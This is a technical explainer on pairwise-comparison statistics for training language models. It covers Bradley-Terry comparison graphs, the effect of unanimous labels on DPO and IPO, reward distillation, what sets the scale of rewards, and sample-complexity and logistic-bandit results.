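A comparison graph shows each answer as a point and each compared pair as a line. In a real dataset, several routes may connect the same two answers. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) builds on earlier work that treats such a graph as an electrical circuit. Each line is a resistor whose conductance (the inverse of its resistance) is the number of labels on that pair times the slope, p(1 − p). The variance of the estimated gap between two answers is then approximately the circuit's resistance between their points. Resistances add along a route, and conductances add across separate routes.

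In the example with rewards of 6, 5 and 0, comparing each good answer with the weak one n times gives a resistance of 405/n + 150/n = 556/n. Comparing the two good answers directly n times gives a resistance of 5.1/n. The variance is 0.14 with 4,000 comparisons of each good answer against the weak one, and 0.15 with 35 direct comparisons, so the circuit is consistent with the sample sizes found above. Adding the 35 direct comparisons to the 8,000 indirect ones would roughly halve the variance.

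The resistance formula leaves out a bias, which can matter when each pair has few labels. Han and colleagues work through a case with two answers that judges never compare directly. Judges compare both of them L times with each of N other answers, and the better one wins two thirds of its comparisons while the worse one wins one third. The variance of the estimated gap is 9/(NL), which falls as N grows. But the estimate is also too large by about 3/(4L) on average, however large N is, because the reward of each other answer must be estimated from only 2L labels. With L = 50 and N = 1,000, this bias is 0.015, slightly more than the standard error of 0.013. Language-model datasets typically have one label per pair, so the formula may understate the error for them, although a reward model that shares features across answers has fewer quantities to estimate.

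Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, asked which pairs judges should compare to best estimate the rewards of many items at once. They proved that with d items and n comparisons, the total squared error scales at best as d²/n. Judges can achieve this rate by comparing every pair, or by comparing one central item with all the others (a star graph). If they arrange the items in a line and compare each only with its neighbours (a path graph), the worst-case error is at least of order d³/n.

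This differs from the examples above, in which a star around a weak answer was wasteful and a path of intermediate answers was efficient, because Shah and colleagues hold the reward range fixed while the number of items grows. Their upper bound contains a factor that equals κ²/4 for the Bradley-Terry model, or about 800 at R = 4, and their ranking of graphs treats it as a constant. They also prove that the worst-case error is infinite if the rewards are unbounded. When the range is small, their advice is sound and chains are inefficient. A chain of ten steps across a gap of 1 gives a variance of 401/n, compared with 5.1/n for a direct comparison.

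Their bounds also assume the worst case for where items sit in the comparison graph, since they allow any assignment of items to positions, as *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out. A path could then put the best answer next to the worst, and the result of that comparison would be nearly deterministic. The chain of intermediate answers works because its answers are in order of quality.

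*Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2021) lets the range of skills grow with the number of players in a tournament, so some games have nearly certain outcomes. If the other players' skills are known, the information about one player is the sum of the slopes of the win-probability curve over that player's games. Suppose neighbouring players differ by 0.1 in skill and everyone plays everyone once. A player in the middle of the table then gets information of about 9.75, as much as 39 evenly matched opponents would provide. Going from 200 players to 2,000 doesn't change this figure, because the extra opponents are so much stronger or weaker that they add almost nothing.

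If each game produced a numerical margin with normally distributed noise, every opponent would be equally informative, and doubling the spacing between players would quadruple the strength of the evidence. If games produce only wins and losses, doubling the spacing also halves the number of useful opponents, so the evidence only doubles. Shah and colleagues found that numerical scores and comparisons scale in the same way apart from constants, but that result also assumes a fixed range.

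Chen, Gao and Zhang's ranking algorithm largely ignores one-sided games. It first uses a small part of the data to sort players into leagues of similar skill. One-sided games help here because few are needed to separate the leagues, but they can be left out when measuring skill within a league. The algorithm then estimates skills from the close games within a league and its neighbours, and ranks players from more distant leagues by league alone. Chen, Gao and Zhang prove that the ranking's error falls about as fast as any method can achieve.

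Pukdee and colleagues extend the graph results to reward models, where most answers appear in only one comparison. They measure connectivity by how much two candidate reward functions that differ on the answers that matter also differ on the pairs in the dataset. In a simulation with 16 items, they drew the rejected answers mostly from the worst items or mostly from the best. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and low connectivity went with poor accuracy. Saturation can't have been the main cause, because the rewards lay between −1 and 1, so even the most one-sided pair was only 88 to 12. A more likely cause is that the extreme datasets rarely compared the items in between.

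They also measured connectivity for real datasets by training reward models on 10,000 pairs from each and testing them on UltraFeedback. A model trained on SHP, which comes from Reddit discussions, reached 78% accuracy. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety, reached 74% and 75%. Their connectivity to the test data was about 1/5 and 1/18 of SHP's. These results fit the theory only loosely, since PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity but was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF. An informative dataset therefore has to cover the kinds of answer on which developers will use the reward, as well as include close pairs.

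### Does the cost depend on the sigmoid?

The e^R growth is a property of the logistic curve, and so of the assumption about judges' errors behind it. For any curve F that turns gaps into probabilities, the information in one label is

F′(Δ)² / [F(Δ)(1 − F(Δ))].

For the sigmoid, F′ equals F(1 − F), so the information reduces to p(1 − p). The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses normally distributed errors instead. Its information falls roughly as e^(−Δ²/2), with Δ measured in standard deviations of the noise, which is faster than any simple exponential. A heavy-tailed curve, such as the Cauchy distribution, allows for occasional very large errors, and its information falls only as 1/Δ³.

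Scaling the three so that a gap of 1.10 means a 75% preference under each makes them comparable. The table gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.5.

| Reward gap | Normal (Thurstone) | Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | Heavy-tailed (Cauchy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 38 | 119 |
| 5 | 880 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 7 | 60,000 | 4,400 | 3,900 |
| 10 | 650 million | 88,000 | 11,000 |

The choice of curve matters a great deal at large gaps, and it also changes the size of the gaps. A 99% win rate means a gap of 3.8 under the normal curve, 4.6 under the logistic and 35 under the Cauchy. Statements such as "the cost grows as e^R" therefore depend on the model that defines R.

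The case against weak opponents depends much less on the choice of curve. With rewards of 6 and 5 for two good answers and 0 for a weak one, telling the good answers apart by comparing each with the weak one takes about 10,000 labels per good answer under the normal curve, 4,000 under the logistic and 7,400 under the Cauchy. Comparing the good answers directly takes about 35 labels under all three. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, any curve must eventually flatten as the reward gap grows, and where it is flat, two good answers have nearly the same win rate against the weak one.

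Careless judging makes one-sided comparisons even less informative. Suppose judges pick at random in 1% of cases, through misclicks or inattention, and the developer knows this rate. Picks for the worse answer are then mostly slips, which carry no information about the gap. Under the logistic curve, the number of labels required at a gap of 7 rises from 4,400 to about 29,000. Separating the two good answers by comparing each with the weak one now takes 8,500 comparisons per answer, while comparing them directly still takes about 35 in total.

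## How wide a range of rewards can comparisons reveal?

Measuring a large reward gap takes many labels because the estimate depends on the few judges who pick the worse answer. If no judge picks it, the labels set a lower limit on the gap but no upper limit. Judges' mistakes also hide large gaps, no matter how many labels developers collect. Beyond a certain range, the fitting procedure and its assumptions therefore determine the size of a fitted reward.

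### When all the judges agree

Suppose n judges compare the two answers about South Africa and all of them pick Ramaphosa. The log-likelihood of a reward gap Δ is n log σ(Δ), which rises towards zero as Δ grows without reaching it. A larger gap always fits better, so no finite maximum likelihood estimate exists.

A training program still returns a finite gap because it stops after finitely many steps. When the gap Δ is large, the slope of the log-likelihood is about n e^(−Δ), so gradient ascent with a small fixed step size increases the gap roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the gap.

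Lester Ford worked out in 1957 when comparisons among more than two items give a unique finite estimate of their rewards. Hunter (2004) restates his condition in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*: such an estimate exists if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If one group won all the comparisons between them, adding the same amount to all its rewards would make those wins more probable and leave the probabilities of comparisons within each group unchanged. Datasets in which each answer appears in only one pair fail Ford's condition.

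Some estimated gaps can be finite while others are infinite or undetermined. Suppose A beats B three times and loses to it once, and both beat C every time. The estimated gap between A and B is log 3, or 1.10, and the gap between either of them and C is infinite. If nobody compared a fourth answer, D, with any of these, its gap to them could be anything. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a procedure for sorting pairs into these cases before fitting. They note that when a fitting program runs out of iterations, it is usually because some of the estimates don't exist.

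Reward models share features between answers, so the relevant condition is complete separation, which Albert and Anderson described for logistic regression in 1984. The data are completely separated if some set of weights predicts every recorded pick correctly. Doubling those weights then doubles every gap and always improves the fit, so no finite estimate fits best. Separation becomes likely when a model has many features relative to the number of labels. Wenpin Tang and Yuting Ye prove that for a wide range of models the change is abrupt in large datasets, with a finite estimate almost certain to exist on one side of a threshold and almost certain not to on the other. Even if the labels are coin flips, a logistic regression with random features can usually separate them once it has more than half as many features as labels. A reward model's billions of parameters are not independent features,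 but with enough training they can fit nearly every label in a typical dataset.

One standard repair is a prior, or equivalently a penalty, that makes large gaps less plausible. Another is Firth's correction, which adds half the logarithm of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood. For a single pair, this is the same as adding half a pick to each answer, so if k of n judges pick the better one, the estimated gap is log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)). Yan (2014) improves an older method that adds a small number ε to the record of wins. The table shows how these repairs handle unanimous labels on one pair.

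| Unanimous labels | Firth's correction | Normal prior with standard deviation 2 | 0.01 of a pick added to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 4.62 |
| 10 | 3.04 | 2.65 | 6.91 |
| 100 | 5.30 | 4.48 | 9.21 |
| 1,000 | 7.60 | 6.43 | 11.51 |

All the repairs give finite gaps, but in the first row, the usual case for language-model data, the gaps range from 1.04 to 4.62. With one label per pair, the developer's choice of repair largely determines the fitted gap.

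### How large a gap can labels establish?

A run of identical picks does rule out small gaps. If judges pick the better answer with probability p, then n of them all do so with probability pⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval:

p = 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 1 − 3/n,

because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The corresponding gap is log((n − 3)/3), or roughly log n − 1.1. A hundred unanimous labels therefore establish a gap above about 3.5, and a thousand establish one above about 5.8. Doubling the number of labels raises the limit by only 0.7. Establishing a gap of 7 takes about 3,300 unanimous labels, and a gap of 10 takes about 66,000.

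This limit applies to direct comparisons. As the previous section showed, a chain of intermediate answers can measure a gap of 10 with about 1,000 labels, because judges disagree at every step.

Random mistakes impose a different limit. Suppose a judge picks at random with probability ε and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. The better answer then wins with probability

(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε/2,

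which can't exceed 1 − ε/2 however large the gap is. A developer who ignores the random picks will never find a gap above log((2 − ε)/ε), even with unlimited labels. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained game-playing agents and simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips, and assumed that 10% of the answers were random. At that rate the largest apparent gap is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. A true gap of 4.60 looks like 2.77, and one of 6.91 looks like 2.93. With 1% random answers the limit is 5.3.

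If judges pick at random 10% of the time, even an infinite reward gap would produce 57 identical picks in a row only about 5% of the time. A developer who sees such runs on many pairs has reason to think the judges are more careful than assumed.

Christiano and colleagues include the 10% rate of random choices in the model's predicted probabilities, which removes the cap, but the fitted gap then depends heavily on the assumed rate. Suppose the better answer wins 94.1% of a very large number of comparisons. The fitted gap is 3.9 if the developer assumes that 8% of choices are random, 4.6 at 10%, and 5.4 at 11%. At 12%, the answer won more often than the model allows, so the gap is infinite again. Few datasets contain enough repeated judgements to estimate the rate this precisely.

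### What unanimous labels do to DPO

An infinite reward gap is a particular problem for DPO, which has no separate reward model that could be penalized or stopped early in training. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one answer always wins, the best policy under DPO's loss never writes the other. This is true for every β, so the penalty for drifting from the reference policy has no effect on the solution.

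This is because the penalty is finite. In the earlier example, the reference policy writes "Ramaphosa" 20% of the time. Moving all the probability to that answer produces a divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.61, so the penalty is 1.61β. Even with β = 100, the penalty is 161, and an infinite reward gap outweighs it.

A pair with a single label always has a unanimous record, even if judges in general might disagree about it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this case with three answers, labelling each pair once so that A beat B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every β they tried.

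They argue that RLHF with a separate reward model suffers less in practice because developers don't fit the reward model fully. An underfitted reward model has finite reward gaps, so β still constrains the policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) similarly finds that when only some reward functions are possible, a large β can protect DPO from overfitting, but it also holds the policy back from answers that really are better.

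Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the trained policy may not even write the winning answers. Suppose judges preferred "Ramaphosa" to "Zuma", and the model can also answer "Nelson Mandela", which no judge has seen. DPO's loss constrains only the winner's probability relative to the loser's, so a policy that writes "Ramaphosa" 1% of the time, "Mandela" 99% and "Zuma" never minimizes the loss just as well as one that always writes "Ramaphosa".

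Their proof assumes that each answer appears in only one pair and has its own adjustable parameter. A real network shares parameters between answers, so training it to favor "Ramaphosa" would also affect how it scores similar text. Fisch and colleagues still think the assumption is fairly realistic, since networks have far more parameters than datasets have labels. They describe β as limiting how fast training approaches the degenerate policy without changing the end point, so a developer who stops early may avoid the most extreme results.

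### Giving the gap a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, called identity preference optimization (IPO). Their starting point is that log-odds reward a tiny rise in a win rate near 100% as much as a large rise near 50%. IPO instead maximizes the win rate itself, which can't exceed 1, minus the usual penalty. For one comparison, let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. IPO's loss is

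(h − 1/(2β))².

IPO sets a target of ½ for DPO's implied reward gap, βh, on every recorded pick. If several judges label the same pair and a share q pick the first answer, the targets of +½ and −½ average to q − ½. The penalty again limits how far the policy moves, even when the labels are unanimous. If the two answers start out equally likely, the trained policy then produces the winner 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1.

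Label smoothing sets a finite target for the reward gap by counting each label as, say, 95% of a pick for the chosen answer and 5% of a pick for the other. The gap that minimizes the loss for a single label is then log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The next table compares the gaps that each loss produces when judges label one pair many times.

| Share picking the better answer | DPO | DPO with 5% label smoothing | IPO |
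|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.77 | 0.49 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.93 | 0.499 |
| 100% | Infinite | 2.94 | 0.50 |

A developer can rescale a whole column by changing β, so the ratios within each column matter more than the absolute numbers. The gap at 99% is 4.2 times the gap at 75% under DPO, 2.9 times under smoothing and 2.0 times under IPO. IPO and smoothing discard most of the difference between a strong preference and an overwhelming one. Few datasets could have measured that difference, but if it is real and the developer has enough labels, DPO can use it.

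Smoothing by 5% produces exactly the same gaps as if 10% of answers were random and the developer ignored this. It shrinks the fitted gap because it adds random answers to the labels. The correction that Christiano and colleagues used, which is easily confused with smoothing, builds random answers into the predictions instead, so it enlarges the gap and leaves the gap for unanimous labels infinite. If the original labels already contain random mistakes, smoothing adds more.

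Another side effect of IPO is that the reward gap between two answers depends on what else is in the dataset, because IPO's reward for an answer is its average win rate against the policy that produced the dataset. If the dataset compares only the two good answers, with rewards of 6 and 5, IPO's reward gap between them is 0.23. If 90% of the dataset's answers are weak ones with a reward of 0 and the rest are split evenly between the two good ones, both good answers win most of their comparisons and the gap falls to 0.03. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 10 in the first case and by 1.3 in the second.

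IPO also adds the same margin to every pair with a single label, however strongly the reference policy favors one answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that this margin may be too small to reverse the reference policy's mistakes. In the South African example, the reference policy makes "Zuma" four times as likely as "Ramaphosa". At β = 1, IPO raises the share of "Ramaphosa" only from 20% to 29%. "Ramaphosa" becomes the likelier answer only if β is below 0.36.

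IPO does not fix the problem that Fisch and colleagues found, so "Mandela" could still take most of the probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO's loss, like DPO's, controls the ratio of two probabilities but not their level. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in their own appendix in which the dataset omits one of three possible answers, and infinitely many policies then minimize the loss.

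Fisch and colleagues' solution is to bring back the reward model. Their method, reward distillation, first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy so that its implied gap on each pair matches the reward model's gap, using a squared loss:

(βh − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])²,

where h is now the change in the log-odds of y₁ over y₂. The target differs from pair to pair, because the reward model pools information from similar answers. The pairs need no labels of their own, so developers can include answers that no judge saw, such as "Mandela". With sufficiently varied pairs, the best policy is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

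A weakness of this method is that any error in the reward model passes to the policy. A reward model trained to convergence on separated data would also have enormous gaps, so the method relies on early stopping or a penalty when training the reward model. Fisch and colleagues also propose a cautious version that uses several plausible reward models and maximizes the policy's improvement under the least favourable one. In their experiments, distillation beat both DPO and IPO on biased preference data and performed about as well as earlier methods on unbiased data. The result on unbiased data suggests that the infinite target does limited damage under normal training.

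A finite target doesn't help if the policy can't represent the true rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a case with three answers whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, and changing it raises the probability of one of the first two answers while lowering that of the other. If most comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises the first answer at the expense of the second, which has the highest reward. This happens even with unlimited labels from judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model. IPO would move the parameter in the same direction, because that is the only way to put the first answer further ahead of the third.

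### Right and wrong solutions that share most of their text

Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, argue that DPO is fragile on mathematics problems because the preferences are nearly deterministic and the answers look alike. A correct solution always beats an incorrect one, so DPO keeps pushing the incorrect one's probability towards zero. But the two may share symbols, intermediate results and steps, so a model that learns to avoid the incorrect solution may also become less likely to write the steps that the correct one needs.

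To measure the conflict, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three datasets and compared how the preferred and rejected answers would change its parameters. The changes were much more opposed on mathematics than on chat answers or one-word film-review labels. The rejected mathematics solutions also consistently produced larger changes than the preferred ones.

Shared text causes no conflict when both solutions open with exactly the same words, because the probability of that opening cancels from the ratio in DPO's loss and training doesn't act on it. The conflict comes from shared steps that appear after the solutions diverge or are worded differently, because the network treats them as similar but their probabilities no longer cancel.

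DPO improved accuracy more than the argument suggests. Oh and colleagues trained three models with β = 0.1 and stopped when accuracy on held-out problems was best. DPO raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.8% to 47.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 43.6% to 45.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and made no difference for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Two variants designed to stop DPO from lowering the probability of correct solutions did worse than plain DPO on Qwen3-4B-Base. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one did slightly better than plain DPO and the other clearly better. Oh and colleagues' own method, which reduces the push against wrong solutions before it becomes excessive, reached 51.8% on Qwen3-4B-Base, 49.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 30.9% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

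Their experiments also cast doubt on how much of the trouble comes from infinite reward gaps. They compared DPO with a simpler method that rewards correct solutions with +1 and incorrect ones with −1, without using the Bradley-Terry model. Accuracy collapsed under that method too after long training. Making solutions that resemble good ones less likely can therefore do harm without an infinite gap, although DPO's objective keeps pushing them down indefinitely when the gap is infinite.

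### What sets the scale of rewards?

If judges never made mistakes and never disagreed, comparisons would reveal the order of the answers but not how far apart their rewards are. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 predict the same error-free choices as rewards of 0, 1 and 100, or any other numbers in the same order, and no number of labels would be enough to tell them apart. In economists' terms, the data identify an ordinal scale but not a cardinal one.

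Reward gaps can be measured only because judges sometimes disagree, and the unit of measurement is the amount of noise in their choices. If a developer switches to more careful judges whose choices are half as noisy, every measured gap between the same answers doubles, and a 75% preference becomes a 90% one. A reward range of 5 from one group of judges and a range of 10 from another may therefore describe the same set of answers.

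The choice probabilities in a dataset may not even come from judges. Developers sometimes take the "chosen" answers from a strong model and the "rejected" ones from a weak model, without asking anyone to compare them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the two answers are drawn independently for each prompt, the Bradley-Terry model fits such data exactly, and the reward of an answer is the logarithm of

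(probability that the strong model writes it) / (probability that the weak model writes it).

Suppose the strong model is 50 times as likely as the weak one to write a certain answer, and both are equally likely to write another. The reward gap between the two answers is then log 50, or about 3.9, whatever a reader would think of them. If the weak model never writes the first answer, the gap is infinite. In such a dataset, a large gap shows only that the answer is good evidence of which model wrote it.

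### Agreement and importance

A large reward gap fitted to human choices means that judges nearly always agree about which answer is better. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as the share of people who prefer one answer to the other. Because people can agree about a trivial difference and disagree about a serious one, a large gap does not necessarily mean a large difference in quality.

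Suppose judges compare two pairs of answers to a question about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. The answers in the first pair are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake, and 99% of judges pick the clean version. In the second pair, one answer gives the correct dose and the other a dangerous one, but only 75% of judges pick the correct answer because many don't know the right figure. The fitted reward gaps are 4.60 for the spelling mistake and 1.10 for the dangerous dose. A reward model that adds these effects would prefer a correctly spelled answer with the dangerous dose to a misspelled answer with the correct one, and would predict that 97% of judges agree.

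If every comparison is equally noisy, judges will agree more often when they perceive a larger difference in quality, and the fitted gap will be proportional to that difference. Many large gaps probably arise this way, such as the gap between a helpful answer and gibberish. But noise varies from pair to pair. A spelling mistake in otherwise identical answers is easy to see, so even people who hardly care about spelling will pick the clean version. Judging a dose takes knowledge that many people lack, so those comparisons are noisier.

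More labels from the same judges can't correct this, because the labels already measure accurately what the judges would choose. To learn how much a difference matters, a developer has to ask the judges about its size. Judges could estimate how much harm or benefit would follow if a user received the worse answer, or they could be offered a gamble. If a judge would accept a guaranteed spelling mistake to avoid a 1% chance of a dangerous dose, the dangerous dose matters at least 100 times as much to that judge. Such questions take longer to answer than a simple comparison, and judges who don't know the correct dose will need to be told it first.

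People may also use a rating scale inconsistently, but poor ratings need not make the result much worse. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) combines ratings with comparisons and proves an error bound at most twice the smaller of the bounds for DPO alone and for ratings alone. The proof assumes that ratings are noisy measurements of the same reward that drives the choices, so it supports using them to estimate strength of preference. In the paracetamol example, the rating question would also have to ask about consequences, since a judge who strongly dislikes spelling mistakes could honestly rate the answer without them as much better.

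## When do consistent labels make learning easier?

In most of statistics, less noise means faster learning, which suggests that consistent judges should help. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023) take this view in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*. They treat a near-even split as a sign of disagreement or indecision, and conclude that low-variance comparisons are usually preferable. Their argument starts from a learner that receives numerical scores. If rewards depend on d features and the scores contain no noise, the learner can work out the whole reward function after trying each feature once.

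The analogy with comparisons is only partly right, because noiseless choices reveal the order of the answers but not how far apart their rewards are.

### Finding the order of two answers

Suppose a developer wants to know only which of two answers judges prefer. If judges choose the better one 99% of the time, a single label gives the right order 99% of the time. If they choose it 60% of the time, the developer needs the majority of about 65 labels to be right 95% of the time. The table compares these label counts with the number needed to measure the reward gap with a standard error of 0.5.

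| Probability of choosing the better answer | Labels for the majority to be right 95% of the time | Labels to measure the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65 | 17 |
| 75% | 9 | 21 |
| 90% | 3 | 44 |
| 99% | 1 | 404 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 4,004 |

Learning which of two answers is better takes fewer labels when the labels are more consistent. Suppose the developer knows how strong the preference is but not which answer it favours. Each pick then multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is the better one by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 at 60% and 99 at 99%. At 60%, picks for one answer also partly cancel picks for the other. A developer who keeps asking until one answer leads by eight picks will need 37 labels on average and will be right 96% of the time.

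*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of RLHF's success to clear human preferences, and derives sharper regret bounds by assuming that the best answer usually beats the alternatives by a wide margin. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies datasets built by sampling N answers and keeping the best. A larger N widens every gap between answers in the reward that these data define, which makes that reward easier to learn. Wider gaps make ranking mistakes rarer, but they also make the size of each gap harder to measure.

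Consistent labels help rank only the two answers being compared. When two good answers each beat a weak one almost unanimously, those labels provide almost no information about which good answer is better.

A developer who uses the reward only to pick the best of several candidate answers needs only their order. Training a policy with a penalty for drifting from its starting point also requires the size of the reward gap between answers, because the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of the better answer over the worse one by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

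### Learning which features matter

A reward model also has to generalize from labelled pairs to new ones. If its reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights form a vector whose direction gives the features' relative importance and determines how the model ranks every pair of answers. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the vector's length, which scales the gaps between rewards but never reverses a preference.

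Hsu and Mazumdar (2024), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, worked out how many labels it takes to find the direction. Applied to comparisons, their model draws the d feature differences between two answers from a standard normal distribution. A judge then picks the first answer with probability σ(s × x·θ), where x is the vector of differences, θ is a weight vector of length one and s is the strength of the signal. The reward gap in a typical pair is therefore about s. To estimate θ to within a distance ε, the best possible method needs roughly

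- d/(s²ε²) labels if s is below about 1,
- d/(sε²) labels if s is between about 1 and 1/ε,
- d/ε labels if s is above about 1/ε,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, which is an angle of about 6 degrees, the formulas give 40,000 at s = 0.5, 10,000 at s = 1, 2,000 at s = 5 and 1,000 at s = 10. Only the ratios are meaningful, because the constants are missing. More consistent judges reduce the number of labels throughout, until the benefit stops at about s = 10.

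Strong signals help because some pairs remain close. At s = 10, judges are nearly unanimous on most pairs, but about 8% still have a reward gap smaller than 1. The share of close pairs falls as 1/s, while each one becomes more informative about the direction of θ. A small rotation of θ changes a close pair's reward gap by an amount proportional to s, and information grows with the square of that change. Total information about direction is therefore proportional to s² × 1/s, or s.

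The benefit stops at s = 1/ε because noise no longer limits the learner. A guess that is off by ε disagrees with the truth only on pairs that fall between the two dividing lines, and the fraction of such pairs is proportional to ε. When judges are nearly deterministic, one such pair is enough to rule out the guess, but the learner still has to encounter one.

Some fitting methods don't benefit from strong signals. Hsu and Mazumdar analyse a simple method that averages the feature differences between chosen and rejected answers. It is close to optimal when signals are weak, but it needs on the order of d/ε² labels however strong the signals are. For stronger signals, they analyse a method that penalizes each wrong prediction by its distance from the dividing line, and another that only counts wrong predictions.

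They left open whether ordinary maximum likelihood does as well. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, proved that it does, given at least on the order of s × d labels. With far fewer, the labels are probably separable, so no finite estimate exists. When s is much larger than 1/ε, a learner can therefore have enough labels to find the direction but too few for maximum likelihood to give a finite length.

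### Why the length gets harder to measure

The falling cost of finding the direction doesn't contradict the rising cost of measuring a large gap. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, give both rates for the same model. For s of at least 1 and n labels, the smallest achievable errors are of order

√(d/(ns)) for the direction and √(s³/n) for the length.

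Doubling s halves the number of labels needed to learn the direction but multiplies the number needed to learn the length by eight. The bound for the length holds even if the learner already knows the direction. Changing the length rescales every reward gap by the same percentage, so it barely alters the small gaps between close pairs. It alters large gaps much more, but the sigmoid is flat there, so the label probabilities hardly change.

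The number of labels needed to measure the length s grows as s³ here, rather than exponentially, because normally distributed features produce pairs with gaps of all sizes, including small ones. If the direction is known, measuring a length of 10 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 3,300 labels. Repeatedly judging a single pair with a gap of 10 would take 88,000 labels to reach the same precision.

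Chen and Mazumdar also find that maximum likelihood tends to overestimate the length when there are many features. In one simulation, with s = 5, 166 features and 4,000 labels, their formula predicts an overestimate of about 0.5, and the simulated average was close to that. A reward model with that error would exaggerate every gap by 10%. They construct a corrected estimator that removes the bias.

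An error in length alone may do little harm in RLHF. Making all rewards 10% too large has the same effect on the trained policy as making β about 9% too small, and developers usually choose β by trial and error. But tuning β can correct the error only if it is the same everywhere. A flexible reward model can overestimate reward gaps for one kind of prompt and underestimate them for another, so no single β corrects both.

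The favourable results also need enough close pairs. Chardon and colleagues call normally distributed features the most favourable case and show that light tails alone are not enough. Without further conditions on how many pairs lie near the dividing line, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with s. For instance, if every feature difference is +1 or −1 and only one feature has weight, every pair has a gap of s or −s, so none is close. A preference dataset that always pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's may have a similar problem.

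### Logistic bandits and the benefit of a flat curve

Research on a related problem, the logistic bandit, reached an even more optimistic conclusion. In a logistic bandit, the learner picks one option per round and sees a success or a failure. An option with features x succeeds with probability σ(x·θ). A website faces this problem when it chooses which advert to show and observes only clicks. Regret is the expected number of clicks lost by not always showing the best advert.

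The first regret bounds were multiplied by κ, the largest inverse slope of the sigmoid. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) points out that an ordinary click rate for adverts, 1 in 1,000, makes κ about 1,000. The next table shows how the bounds improved. Its values are for 10 features, a million rounds and κ = 1,000, and leave out constants and logarithms.

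| Result | Regret after T rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filippi and colleagues, 2010 | κd√T | 10,000,000 |
| Faury and colleagues, first algorithm | d√(κT) | 316,000 |
| Faury and colleagues, second algorithm | d√T + κd² | 110,000 |
| Abeille and colleagues, long-run part | d√(T/κ*) | 316 |

The 2010 bound is useless in this example because it exceeds a million clicks, the most that can be lost in a million rounds. Faury and colleagues trace the problem to an analysis that combined two worst cases, which can't both apply to the same option. It used the flattest part of the curve to judge how little the learner finds out, and the steepest part to judge how much a mistake lowers the click rate. Where the curve is flat, outcomes are nearly always the same and the weights are hard to estimate, but a mistake there hardly changes the click rate. Their second algorithm moves κ into a term that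 doesn't grow with √T.

Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2021), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, showed that a flat curve can help. In the long run, their algorithm's regret is of order d√(T/κ*), where κ* is the inverse slope at the best option, and they proved that no algorithm can do better in general. The table's example assumes that κ* is also 1,000. A good learner spends most of its time near the best option, so if the curve is flat there, most of its mistakes add little regret.

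The learner also loses some reward at the start, from about d² to κd², or 100 to 100,000 in the example. The amount depends on how often it tries what Abeille and colleagues call detrimental arms, which are far worse than the best option and almost always fail. The learner loses a lot of reward on each try and learns little. *Enjoying Non-Linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi, 2026) extends the long-run benefit to problems with more than two outcomes, such as a shopper who may buy an item, save it or leave.

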